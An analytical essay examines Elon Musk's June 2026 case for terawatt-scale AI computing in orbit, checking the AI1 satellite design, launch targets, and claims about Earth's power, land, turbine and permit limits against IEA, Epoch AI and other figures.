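# Elon Musk's June 2026 case for terawatt-scale AI computing in orbit

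## What Musk proposed in June 2026

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites, that carries AI chips and runs them on solar power. On June 8, 2026, Elon Musk, chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, presented a draft design for one, called AI1. He also set out a plan to launch such satellites in growing numbers until they add a terawatt of AI computing every year. A terawatt is a trillion watts, which Musk says is about twice the United States' current electricity consumption.

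Nearly all AI computing happens in data centers on the ground, which are large buildings full of racks. A rack is a cabinet roughly the size of a wardrobe that holds chips with their power supplies, cabling and cooling. Most of what surrounds the racks supplies electricity or removes heat. Musk proposes instead to put one rack's worth of chips on a spacecraft, with solar panels for electricity and radiators for the heat, and to send the results down through SpaceX's communication satellites. SpaceX has some relevant experience. According to Fortune (2026), it has launched more than 80 percent of the mass that reached orbit each year since 2023, and in March 2026 it was operating about 9,600 satellites for its Starlink internet service.

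### From the xAI merger to the share sale

Musk outlined the plan in February. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX took over xAI, the Musk company that develops the Grok chatbot. SpaceDaily's *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers* (2026) reported that the purpose was to build a constellation of satellites working as data centers. According to Telecompetitor's summary of Musk's memo on the merger, each ton of satellite would supply 100 kilowatts (kW) of computing, and launching millions of tons a year would add 100 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) of capacity annually, with a path to a terawatt. Musk also wrote that the world could not meet AI's electricity demand by ordinary means, a statement that PitchBook's *Countdown to launch* (2026) cited in June. Forrester's *Musk merges SpaceX with xAI* (2026) reported his forecast that space would be the cheapest place to generate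 AI compute within two to three years.

In May SpaceX filed for an initial public offering (IPO), and in the filing it gave "as early as 2028" as the date for deploying AI satellites. On June 8 it posted a video on X. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026) gives the video's length as about 30 minutes. Dan Huot hosts it from a SpaceX building in Bastrop, Texas, and talks with Musk and Ian Dahl of the Starlink team.

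SpaceX unveiled the plan during its quiet period, the weeks in which a company about to list normally avoids promotion, and PitchBook called the unveiling unusual for that reason. SpaceX was due to price its shares on June 11, and trading was due to begin on June 12. It was seeking $75 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, with orbital computing at the center of the pitch, according to Quartz. The offering gave the speakers every reason to pick the favorable end of a range and left investors only days to check the engineering figures, though it does not make those figures wrong.

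Musk begins with the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they harness the power of a planet, a star, or a galaxy. In The Singju Post's (2026) transcript, he says that Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's output, and that most of this sunlight falls on water or on land too near the poles to be useful. His distant goal is a "microsol", a millionth of the Sun's power. By his figure, that is 2,000 times all the sunlight that strikes Earth, so it would have to be collected in space.

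The Kardashev argument does little to support the nearer goal of adding one terawatt of computing a year in orbit. Earth receives well over 150,000 terawatts of sunlight, so someone could accept everything Musk says about the Kardashev scale and still put the next several terawatts on the ground. The case for orbit in the 2020s and 2030s has to rest on practical matters such as power lines, permits, rockets and prices.

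In the rest of the conversation, Musk says that to scale, SpaceX needs the capacity to launch mass to orbit, solar power with radiators, and chips. Starship, the very large rocket that SpaceX is still testing, would carry the mass to orbit. AI1 is meant to provide the solar power and radiators. Musk would begin with chips already on the market and later add a giant chip factory, the Terafab.

### The AI1 design

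Musk described AI1 as "a draft version of the version 1". Most of the figures below come from the conversation, but the height and the power per ton come from SpaceX's *Starmind* page. Starmind is the name the company later gave to the planned constellation.

| Feature | Figure |
|---|---|
| Computing power | 150 kW peak, 120 kW average |
| Size when deployed | 70 m wingspan, 20 m height |
| Solar array | 250 watts per square meter |
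| Radiators, double-sided | 1,400 watts per square meter |
| Laser links | about 1 terabit per second |
| Altitude | 600 to 800 km |
| Specific power | 70 kW per metric ton |
| Equivalent on the ground | about one Nvidia GB300 rack |

People in the field measure computing in watts, which are units of electric power, because sites run short of electricity and because a builder can fix the power supply years before choosing the chips. The amount of computing per watt varies between chips and rises with each generation, so a gigawatt will provide much more computing in 2030 than in 2026. The GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Musk put the rack's peak draw at around 140 kW, said that real workloads almost never reach it, and took 120 kW as the realistic average. At that average, a gigawatt would power about 8,300 AI1 satellites carrying about 600,000 GPUs.

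The areas can be calculated from the same figures. At 250 watts per square meter, a 150 kW supply needs 600 square meters of solar array, a little more than two tennis courts. The satellite also needs large radiators, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away and the heat can leave only as infrared light. Shedding 150 kW at 1,400 watts per square meter takes 107 square meters of panel. This is consistent with SpaceX's slides, which Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* reports as giving "up to 110." Each panel radiates about 700 watts per square meter from each of its two faces and stands edge-on to the Sun to absorb little sunlight.

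The power margin looks thin. Quartz reported a total rating of 150 kW for the panels, which is also the chips' peak draw. When the chips draw their average of 120 kW, about 30 kW remains for pumps, lasers and everything else aboard, but nothing remains at peak draw unless batteries cover the difference.

Specific power, the kilowatts of computing per ton of satellite, determines how much mass SpaceX has to launch. At 70 kW per ton, an AI1 weighs about two tons (1.7 if SpaceX based that figure on average power, 2.1 if on peak power). February's memo had assumed 100 kW per ton, so a million tons of satellites built to this first published design would provide 70 GW of computing instead of the memo's 100 GW. AI1 is only a first version, and Musk expects the solar and radiator figures to improve.

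#### The orbit

SpaceX intends to fly AI1 in a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes near both poles and keeps the same angle to the Sun all year. At the right tilt, the pull of Earth's equatorial bulge turns the orbit's plane exactly once a year, which maintains that angle. A sun-synchronous satellite that crosses the equator at noon and midnight still spends around a third of each lap in Earth's shadow. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the satellite follows the line between day and night and is in sunlight almost all the time. SpaceX does not use the term "dawn-dusk" on its page, but it promises continuous solar power, and only that version of the orbit comes close to providing it. Google has chosen the same orbit for its own orbital computing project, Suncatcher, according to The Next Web.

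Distance would add little delay at this altitude. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so Musk could fairly say that the satellites would be about three milliseconds away.

#### The kind of work

The two main kinds of AI computing are training and inference. In training, a very large number of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust a model's parameters, constantly exchanging results. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, and a single rack can often handle a request alone. Musk and Dahl use neither term in the June video, speaking only of "compute" and "workloads".

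The omission matters because GPUs communicate much faster within a rack than between racks. Inside a GB300 rack, the scale-up network lets the 72 GPUs act almost as one machine. The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* (2026) puts that network's bandwidth in terabytes per second. The links between racks form the scale-out network. AI1 can keep the scale-up network because the whole rack flies together. For the scale-out network, it has lasers with a total bandwidth of about one terabit per second, which is an eighth of a terabyte. That is plenty for sending answers to Earth, but it is a much narrower channel for thousands of satellites trying to train one model.

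SpaceX has changed the satellite's payload since June but kept the specification. When the company's Starmind site appeared in July, Notebookcheck found the same power figures of 120 and 150 kW and the same dimensions. In June Musk had spoken of designs for Nvidia chips and for Google's TPUs, but on the August 4 earnings call he said the company would now build exclusively on Nvidia (SpaceX, 2026). He described the satellite as "essentially an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 computer", referring to the rack that succeeds the GB300. Launches would start in 2027.

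### How easy Musk said it would be

Musk said that no missing "magic" stood in the way of data centers in orbit, that much of the technology already existed for the next generation of Starlink satellites, and that SpaceX did not consider this "a super hard problem compared to things we already do". The Decoder's headline has him calling orbital data centers "no big deal", but he did not use those words, which appear in neither The Singju Post's transcript nor a second, time-stamped one, *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* (2026).

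The comparison carries most of the meaning. Among the things SpaceX already does is the attempt to build a rocket that can land and fly again without refurbishment, which Musk had called "incredibly difficult" a few minutes earlier. A problem can be a good deal easier than that and still be hard. (Musk did call something trivial in August, again by comparison with reusable rockets. It was data centers on the ground.)

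Musk also said that AI1 is "much simpler than a Starlink satellite" because it needs solar cells, a radiator and some laser links but none of Starlink's large phased-array antennas, the flat panels that steer radio beams electronically. Dahl added that it is "just a little bit bigger". Musk's claim is plausible if "simpler" means that the design has fewer complicated parts. It doesn't address how well chips designed for air-conditioned data centers will work in orbit, or what happens when one fails and no technician can reach it.

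### The timetable

Near the end of the conversation, Musk set a target for SpaceX to be adding AI computing in space at an annualized rate of roughly 1 GW by the end of 2027. The rate would rise to 10 GW a year at the end of 2028 and perhaps 100 GW a year at the end of 2029. It would then climb toward a terawatt a year, depending on progress in chipmaking, but Musk gave no date for this. Later still, an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon would send satellites into space from lunar factories and increase the rate another thousandfold.

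Musk said people should take the dates for these targets "with a grain of salt" because they were "just our best guess" and "not a promise of what we'll do", a caveat that many retellings omit. He described everything after the first gigawatt as an aspiration. It would be a mistake to treat 100 GW in 2029 as a commitment, whether in judging SpaceX or in forecasting.

All of the targets are rates of capacity added per year, which are easily confused with installed capacity, the amount running at a given moment. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk reveals his grand ambitions for SpaceX ahead of IPO* first gives "an annual deployment pace of 1 gigawatt" and a few paragraphs later "1 GW by end of 2027". SpaceX's installed computing capacity on the ground, for example, grew from 1 GW at the end of March 2026 to 1.4 GW at the end of June, a rate of 1.6 GW a year.

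A rate of 1 GW a year in December 2027 means launching about 83 megawatts that month, or some 700 AI1 satellites. If the rate had been growing smoothly by a factor of ten a year, the total in orbit would be the annual rate divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 0.43 GW at the end of 2027. That estimate is generous, since it assumes that launches were climbing all through the year. Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX may by then have closer to 10 GW than 5 on the ground. Even if SpaceX meets Musk's first target, orbit would hold around a twentieth of the company's computing, and SpaceX would be adding capacity there more slowly than it did on land in the spring of 2026.

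If SpaceX launched a terawatt of capacity a year and each satellite lasted five years, installed capacity would level off at five terawatts. A reader who mistakes the annual launch rates for installed totals therefore expects too much capacity in 2027 and too little in the long run.

The dates are also hard to reconcile. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that SpaceX had told investors to expect its first orbital computing demonstrations in late 2027, as a proof of concept rather than a commercial service. According to SpaceX's own page, the company plans to produce and deploy thousands of satellites "starting as soon as late 2027". It could do both in the same quarter only if the demonstrations revealed nothing that needed fixing, because a rate of seven hundred satellites a month would leave no time for a redesign.

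Musk guessed that the existing chip industry would reach about 100 GW of AI compute a year, which is also the rate his plan sets for space at the end of 2029. Unless the Terafab is producing chips by then, the satellites would need roughly everything the industry makes. SpaceX has asked American regulators to license a million satellites, which would average 120 GW in total if they were all AI1s. Reaching the final target of a terawatt a year with AI1s would mean launching more than eight million annually. The target would therefore require much more powerful satellites than the one Musk showed, or far more of them than SpaceX has applied for.

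### The case as an argument

Musk never set all this out as a formal argument, and the parts come from different occasions. Most of the material on sunlight, the satellite and scaling comes from the video. The claim that Earth is short of power appears in the February memo and again on SpaceX's page, where the company cites the growing difficulty of finding electricity on the ground. The claim about cost also dates from February, and Musk does not say in the June conversation that computing in orbit will be cheaper.

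A power shortage on Earth and low costs in orbit can partly substitute for each other as reasons to move AI computing to space. AI companies will pay extra for orbit if the ground cannot supply the power they need. If orbit is cheaper, they will go there even when Earth has power to spare. In practice, a shortage usually means higher prices and longer waits rather than no power at all, so the cost comparison matters more. The plan needs the claims about sunlight, the satellite and scaling to hold in either case.

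Musk also assumes that the work AI companies want done will run on separate satellites, each carrying one rack, and that space has room for them. He addressed the second assumption briefly: "it's not like space is going to get crowded".

1. Demand for AI computing will outgrow the power and the sites that Earth can offer.
2. Sunlight in orbit is nearly continuous and, for any purpose now in view, unlimited.
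3. A satellite that turns this sunlight into computing is not a hard problem for SpaceX and needs no technology that does not yet exist.
4. Rockets, solar cells and chips can all scale until a terawatt of new computing reaches orbit each year.
5. Within a few years, orbit will be the cheapest place to compute.

Conclusion: AI computing should grow in orbit, to a terawatt of new capacity a year.

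## Whether Earth is running out of power and sites for AI

In the June video, Musk said little about the first premise, that Earth is short of power and sites for AI. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says that satellites avoid the need for "massive power plants on Earth" and that the land where solar power works is "quite small". He gave his reasons four months earlier, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe. In Patel's transcript, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, the first 37 minutes are about orbital data centers, and much of that discussion is about electricity.

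### Why Musk expects a shortage

Patel first objected that energy makes up only 10 to 15 percent of the cost of owning a data center, so moving to free sunlight cannot save much. Musk replied that the issue was whether companies could get the energy at all. Chip production is growing roughly exponentially, he said, while electrical output outside China is "more or less flat", so companies will end up with chips they cannot turn on. Patel and Collison then proposed ways to get more electricity, and Musk explained why he thought each would be too slow.

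Musk said that buying power from the grid is slow because utilities move at the pace of the commissions that regulate them. Before a utility connects a very large customer, it studies the effect on its network, and he said that this study alone takes a year. Collison asked why AI companies don't build private power plants next to their data centers, known in the industry as "behind the meter" power. xAI did that for Colossus 2, its second large site in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk replied that gas turbines for such plants are "sold out through 2030". He attributed the shortage to the turbines' blades and vanes, which only three companies in the world cast. Buyers can get the other parts 12 to 18 months sooner, and he thought that SpaceX and Tesla would probably have to make blades and vanes themselves.

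Musk conceded more on solar power, agreeing that Colossus would be much easier to run on solar panels if the United States did not charge tariffs of several hundred percent on imported ones. Patel had said that a terawatt of solar would take about 1 percent of the country's land. Musk did not dispute the area, but when Patel mentioned covering Nevada, he answered, "Try getting the permits for that." Collison pointed out that Texas and Nevada have enough private land for the next Colossus and the one after it. Musk replied that solar cell production can only grow so fast, and that SpaceX and Tesla were working toward 100 GW a year.

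He also argued that outsiders underestimate how much power a site needs. He adds 40 percent to the chips' power draw for cooling during the worst hour of a Memphis summer, then another 20 to 25 percent so that generators can go offline for service. His total is a gigawatt of generation for 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, or about 3 kW each. The arithmetic roughly holds. A rack of 72 GPUs averaging 120 kW draws 1.67 kW per GPU, and his two multipliers raise that to 2.8 or 2.9 kW, leaving a little for networking and storage. By these numbers, a ground site with as many GPUs as a gigawatt of AI1 satellites would need about 1.8 GW of generating equipment, though it would seldom run all of it at once.

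Musk moves between three claims in these answers, and each needs different evidence. The physical claim is that Earth lacks enough sunlight, fuel or land. The claim about building speed is that Earth has enough resources, but power plants and transmission lines are built more slowly than chips. The political claim is that companies could build in time, but governments or neighbors will not let them.

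The evidence is against a physical limit on building a terawatt of AI computing on Earth, but it supports a limit on how fast that can be done, at least until about 2030. Political limits exist in some places, but companies have often been able to build elsewhere.

### How much electricity AI uses

Forecasters usually give electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A terawatt running continuously would use 8,760 TWh in a year, so dividing an annual figure in TWh by 8.76 gives the average in gigawatts. The table's worldwide data center figures come from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The figure for all the world's electricity comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. For the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's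 *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) is based on the number of servers and chips that companies are buying.

| Electricity use | TWh a year | Average GW |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers worldwide, 2025 | 485 | 55 |
| Data centers worldwide, 2030 (forecast) | 950 | 108 |
| US data centers, 2024 | 192 | 22 |
| US data centers, 2030 (forecast) | 649 | 74 |
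| All uses, United States, 2024 | about 4,100 | about 470 |
| All uses, worldwide, 2025 | 28,600 | 3,265 |
| One continuous terawatt | 8,760 | 1,000 |

Musk's figure of half a terawatt for average American electricity consumption is about right, but he exaggerates in claiming that electricity outside China is flat. According to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, US demand rose by 2.8 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025, and demand in the European Union also rose in both years. The United States should add more than 420 TWh over the next five years, equivalent to an average of about 48 GW. That growth is slow compared with that of AI sites, whose consumption rose by 50 percent in 2025.

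The table covers every kind of data center. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA from the same week as Musk's video, Kauf (2026) projects that consumption at AI sites will triple between 2025 and 2030, while consumption at conventional ones will grow by 40 percent. Together with the totals, those growth rates imply that AI sites used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh in 2030, an average of 58 GW. In the IEA's central forecast, then, AI sites worldwide will use about a seventeenth as much power in 2030 as Musk eventually wants to add every year.

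Musk, by contrast, told Patel and Collison that in five years SpaceX would be launching at least a few hundred gigawatts of AI a year, more than the cumulative total on Earth. The IEA's forecast can't refute him, because it is a forecast of electricity consumption, which is limited by supply. The agency kept its central outlook close to the one it published in 2025, despite the investment boom, because it thinks bottlenecks in energy and chip supply make faster growth less likely.

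Smith and colleagues instead counted the chips and estimated how much electricity they would use, without modeling changes in the availability of grid power. In their reference case, electricity use by American data centers grows by 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030. The IEA projects growth of 465 TWh for data centers worldwide between 2025 and 2030. These estimates are unlikely to both be right unless nearly all of the growth happens in the United States. Some of the gap may be electricity that the chips would use but their owners won't be able to get because of the power bottleneck.

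Some of the variation in these estimates is surely due to poor data. McCarthy (2026) reported an Energy Institute estimate that American data centers used nearly 313 TWh in 2025, 63 percent more than Smith and colleagues found for the year before. For 2030, Smith and colleagues give an outer range of 521 to 843 TWh. In *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), EPRI, the American utilities' research institute, put its range for 2030 60 percent above its earlier scenarios.

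All of these forecasts are fragile because they depend on two large, opposing trends. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But people keep moving to tasks such as video generation and long-running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. A modest error about either trend would change a forecast by far more than the forecasters differ from one another. Demand could plausibly reach several hundred gigawatts in the 2030s, as Musk's case requires, but he gave no estimate of it and said only that he expects people will always find a use for more computing.

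### The land for a terawatt of solar power

The physical limit is the easiest of the three to check. Suppose a terawatt of continuous electricity had to come entirely from solar panels on the ground, with batteries for the night. The capacity factor is a panel's average output as a share of its rated peak, and Patel's 25 percent is a reasonable value for a sunny place. The other assumptions below are round numbers, chosen to avoid favoring ground-based solar.

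| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Day, night and weather | 25 percent capacity factor | 4 TW of panels |
| Losses in the batteries | 10 percent more panels | 4.4 TW |
| Winter and cloudy weeks | half as many panels again | 6.6 TW |
| Panel area | 220 watts per square meter in full sun | 30,000 km² |
| Gaps between rows, roads, equipment | panels cover a quarter of the site | 120,000 km² |
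| Storage | 16 hours at full load | 16 TWh of batteries |

The solar farms would cover 0.08 percent of Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometers of land. They would cover 1.3 percent of the land in the United States, or about two-fifths of Nevada. Patel's 1 percent was a fair estimate. Solar farms on half that area, 60,000 square kilometers, would produce as much electricity as the United States now uses on average.

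A terawatt of computing on the ground needs more than a terawatt of electricity, because a data center also has to power its cooling. If that overhead is 40 percent, the land needed grows to 168,000 square kilometers. If a terawatt of computing is added each year and equipment lasts five years, the total levels off at five terawatts. With the same overhead, that would need 840,000 square kilometers, which is a fifth more than the area of Texas and a little under 0.6 percent of Earth's land.

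Musk says in the video that little land suits solar power. Even if only a tenth of Earth's land were suitable, a terawatt would need less than 1 percent of that tenth.

Computing on Earth would reach a physical limit at about a thousand times the terawatt scale. Musk told Patel that his lunar launcher might eventually send up a petawatt (a thousand terawatts) of AI satellites a year. One petawatt on the ground would take 120 million square kilometers, or four-fifths of all land. Musk's statement in the same interview that "you can't scale very much on Earth" would have been right for petawatts, but when Patel asked whether by "very much" he meant terawatts, Musk said yes.

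The table also shows that there is plenty of land to do this on the ground, but the panels and batteries would take a long time to make. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the world's solar output should rise by more than 600 TWh a year. At that pace, supplying a continuous terawatt would take all of the world's solar growth for nearly fifteen years. The batteries would have to deliver 1,000 GW through the night, and the IEA expects data centers worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030.

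Musk's own solar plans weaken his case. If SpaceX and Tesla reach 100 GW of solar cells a year and install them on the ground, each year's cells would supply about 15 GW of continuous power after all the margins in the table. The IEA expects the average draw of all data centers worldwide to grow by about 11 GW a year until 2030. The two companies' planned output would therefore more than cover that growth, if they could also get the batteries and permits. A panel produces several times more power in orbit, which is a reason to prefer orbit on cost and convenience, but it doesn't show that computing on the ground will hit a hard limit.

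### How fast anyone can build

Musk's claim about delay is better supported. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, a new site can wait up to seven years for electricity, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The year-long utility study he mentions is only the start of that wait. CSIS also says developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price, which fits his reply to Patel's opening objection.

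He is also roughly right about turbines. The IEA reports that orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's account of the agency's findings, gives lead times of five years for a gas turbine and two to three years for a transformer. A gas turbine ordered in mid-2026 would therefore arrive in 2031. Manufacturers could shorten the queue by building factories, but the newsletter forecasts only a modest expansion of existing ones, because manufacturers are wary of adding much capacity in the short term. Their caution makes sense if they fear the AI boom will end before a new factory has paid for itself. It also means the shortage could last beyond 2030 even if there is no physical obstacle to ending it.

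Companies have still managed to build large AI sites. The research group Epoch AI tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that xAI was clearing land beside an existing building in Memphis at the end of February 2025. By October the site could supply 239 megawatts (MW) to its computing hardware. That capacity reached 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June, less than sixteen months after the first clearing. Epoch AI expects 1,531 MW early in 2027.

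These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that about 80 percent of its figures for a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. By its estimates, Colossus 2 grew by just over 1 GW a year between October 2025 and June 2026. Musk hopes the entire satellite program will reach that rate at the end of 2027. xAI reached it at one site during the turbine shortage, while Musk was describing how difficult that was.

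Other companies have built at a similar scale to Colossus 2, though Musk would cite that site as proof of his point because his team needed what he called a series of miracles to build it. In November 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 second, behind the 1,037 MW site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and ahead of OpenAI's 824 MW site in Abilene, Texas. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

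Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, is often grouped with these sites, but it isn't yet an example of fast building. An older forecast in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the start of its first phase in January 2028. The November ranking lists Hyperion among the largest planned sites, with 1,632 MW due in 2028. The largest project on that list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the record capacity will have taken about sixteen months to double instead of ten. That could be an early sign of the limit Musk describes. It could equally be because Epoch AI lists only projects under construction, and a company that takes less than two years to build a site may not yet have started one due in mid-2028.

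#### Ways around the queue

Developers who cannot wait for the grid are turning to gas. A third of the data centers planned in the United States would generate their own power, mostly from gas, according to a study by the research firm Cleanview described in E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Estimates of the total differ. Kauf counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects for American data centers, while *The IEA Weighs in* gives 70 GW of proposed on-site capacity and only 5.6 GW under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to be powering data centers by 2030.

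The load of an AI data center can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and a site that runs on its own gas generators has no grid to absorb the swings or take over when a generator fails. The IEA calculates that the operator therefore has to install 30 to 70 percent more generating equipment than the site demands. Musk allows only 20 to 25 percent extra, for servicing, so he may have understated his own case on this point. The IEA also doubts that on-site gas is a faster route for data centers in general, because projects that avoid the wait for a grid connection have to wait for turbines instead.

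Not all of them need turbines, however. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, describes an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of computing capacity and no grid connection. It runs on more than five hundred gas engines of 4.25 MW each. These piston engines have none of the cast blades and vanes that Musk called the limiting factor. Five hundred of them can generate about 2.1 GW, roughly 50% more than the computing capacity. That margin, before accounting for cooling, is in the middle of the IEA's range for overbuilding. A company willing to buy that much spare equipment can get a gigawatt without waiting for a turbine.

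The existing grid may also have a good deal of spare capacity. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble getting it to them. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand in the year, so power plants and lines have capacity to spare most of the time. A Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) article reports a Duke University finding that American grids could take on roughly 100 GW of new load without new power plants or lines if the new customers drew less power during hours of peak demand. Data centers can do this by slowing down their work or switching to batteries and generators, and the IEA recommends that grid operators offer faster connections to those that agree to do so. Half the Duke figure would nearly match the growth that Smith and colleagues foresee in the United States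 to 2030, which averages 52 GW, but the spare capacity would have to be where the data centers are, and often it will not be.

Sites could also run on solar panels and batteries. Musk called scaling solar on Earth "a good way to go" if a company has time to find the land and get the permits. On the assumptions in the table, a gigawatt campus would need 120 square kilometers of land, a square 11 km on a side, and 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries. Burning gas during cloudy weeks would reduce the land and batteries needed. Such a site is feasible in West Texas but not in Northern Virginia, and it would take much more land than the gas engines in Shackelford County.

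The evidence suggests a limit on the speed of growth, which raises costs and delays projects but does not stop growth. How much this helps the case for orbit depends on timing. Musk's best guess was that SpaceX would be adding 100 GW a year in orbit at the end of 2029. If SpaceX met that date while buyers were still waiting for turbines, orbit would relieve a real shortage. If it was several years late, the satellites might arrive as the shortage was ending, since the IEA thinks investment in relieving the bottlenecks could allow faster growth after 2030.

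The limit on speed becomes much more serious at a terawatt a year. The IEA expects world electricity consumption to rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027, an average increase of about 120 GW a year. Adding a terawatt of computing on the ground every year would require electricity supply to grow more than eight times as fast for AI alone, and no forecast comes close to that. Musk's strongest argument therefore depends on a scale of demand that nobody has yet observed, and it works only if SpaceX can build and launch a terawatt a year more easily than the rest of the world's industry can install one.

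### Permits, tariffs and neighbors

Colossus 2 is also the best-documented example of a political limit. Musk said that xAI had trouble getting permits in Tennessee, so it put its turbines a few miles away in Mississippi and ran high-voltage lines back to the site. Epoch AI says only that xAI possibly did this to get faster approval. Building across the state line added expense and work, but the site still went from cleared land to nearly a gigawatt in under sixteen months.

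Opposition to data centers is growing. The IEA's 2026 assessment describes communities pushing back against projects and planning systems struggling with the number of applications, and it calls data centers a "highly visible flashpoint" for worries about energy prices and the environment. Outside the United States, people in Johor, Malaysia, one of the world's largest data center hubs, protested in February 2026 against the industry's use of water, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

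The IEA reported in 2025 that several jurisdictions had imposed moratoriums on new data centers while grid operators worked through a backlog of connection requests and assessed how much their networks could carry. Moratoriums of this kind stem from delays in expanding the grid rather than from politics, and a government can lift them once the lines are in place.

Developers have exposed themselves to more opposition than necessary. Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Companies that were running out of sites would presumably build in less populated places. EPRI does, however, see new capacity appearing outside the established markets, and takes this as a sign that developers, especially those building large training centers, are giving more weight to power and land. Developers can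 also build abroad, where a little over 60 percent of data center electricity use already occurs, according to the Energy Institute. Musk exempted China from his claim about flat electricity output, though American companies can hardly put their best chips there.

How far opposition to data centers goes may depend on their effect on household bills. The IEA finds that data centers do not necessarily raise electricity prices, because on a grid with spare power a large, steady customer can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more sales. Where supply is tight, new plants and lines can raise prices, and neighbors there have the most reason to object.

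Tariffs on solar panels are a different kind of political limit because they apply to the whole country. Musk named them as the obstacle when Patel asked whether Colossus could have run on solar power. But a tariff is one government's decision, so it is weak evidence that Earth cannot supply the power.

Patel suggested to Musk that space was "really a regulatory play". Musk answered that scaling is harder on the ground than in space, which is a claim about permits in both places. SpaceX would be exchanging one set of permits for another. It needs a license for its million satellites, and Musk told Patel that the company is preparing for 10,000 launches a year, more than one an hour. People living near launch sites that busy might also object.

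## What sunlight in orbit offers

Supplying a continuous terawatt from solar farms on the ground would take about 6.6 TW of panels, plus batteries for every night. Musk's second premise is that orbit removes most of the need for those extra panels and batteries. He says a panel produces five times as much energy in space, which is about right compared with a sunny site on the ground. He also appeals to the Kardashev scale, but that argument holds only for amounts of power about a thousand times larger than the terawatt in his plan.

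### From sunlight to 150 kilowatts

Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts. Air absorbs and scatters part of that light, and manufacturers rate their panels under sunlight of 1,000 watts per square meter, roughly what reaches the ground around midday under a clear sky. A panel in orbit receives the full amount whenever it faces the Sun and is outside Earth's shadow.

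Most of that light never becomes electricity. The table shows the losses in a silicon panel, in round numbers. The conversion and aging figures fall within the ranges that *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) gives for spacecraft.

| Step | Assumption | Watts per square meter |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight above the atmosphere | panel faces the Sun | 1,361 |
| Cell efficiency | 24 percent | 327 |
| Packing | cells cover 93 percent of the panel | 304 |
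| Heat | 15 percent loss at about 70 °C | 258 |
| Wiring and voltage conversion | 8 percent loss | 238 |
| Aging | 15 percent loss by the end of life | 202 |

Heat reduces a solar panel's output, and in orbit there is no air to carry it away. Silicon cells lose about a third of a percent of their output for each degree above 25 °C, the temperature at which manufacturers rate them. Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, calculate that their thin-film panels would settle at about 90 °C in constant sunlight. At that temperature, a silicon panel would lose over a fifth of its rated output.

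AI1's 600 square meters of array are based on Musk's figure of 250 watts per square meter, which is 18 percent of the incoming sunlight. That is close to the table's result for a new panel before conversion losses.

Other estimates fall above and below Musk's. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) allows 15 square kilometers for 5 GW, or 333 watts per square meter, but accounts only for the cells' efficiency. Turyshev's base case, which includes aging and the spacecraft's own power needs, requires 5,640 square meters per megawatt of computing. At that rate, AI1 would need about 680 square meters for its average load of 120 kW and 850 for its peak.

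Musk did not say whether his 250 watts describes a new panel or an old one. Turyshev expects a panel to keep between 75 and 95 percent of its original output by the end of its life. If AI1's array supplies 150 kW when new, it would end up supplying between 112 and 142 kW, and the low end would not cover even the chips' average draw. SpaceX could fix this with a larger, heavier array. Even with the best arrays in Turyshev's range, which produce 165 watts per kilogram, guaranteeing 120 kW in the worst case would add about 60 kg to a two-ton satellite, and guaranteeing 150 kW would add about 300 kg.

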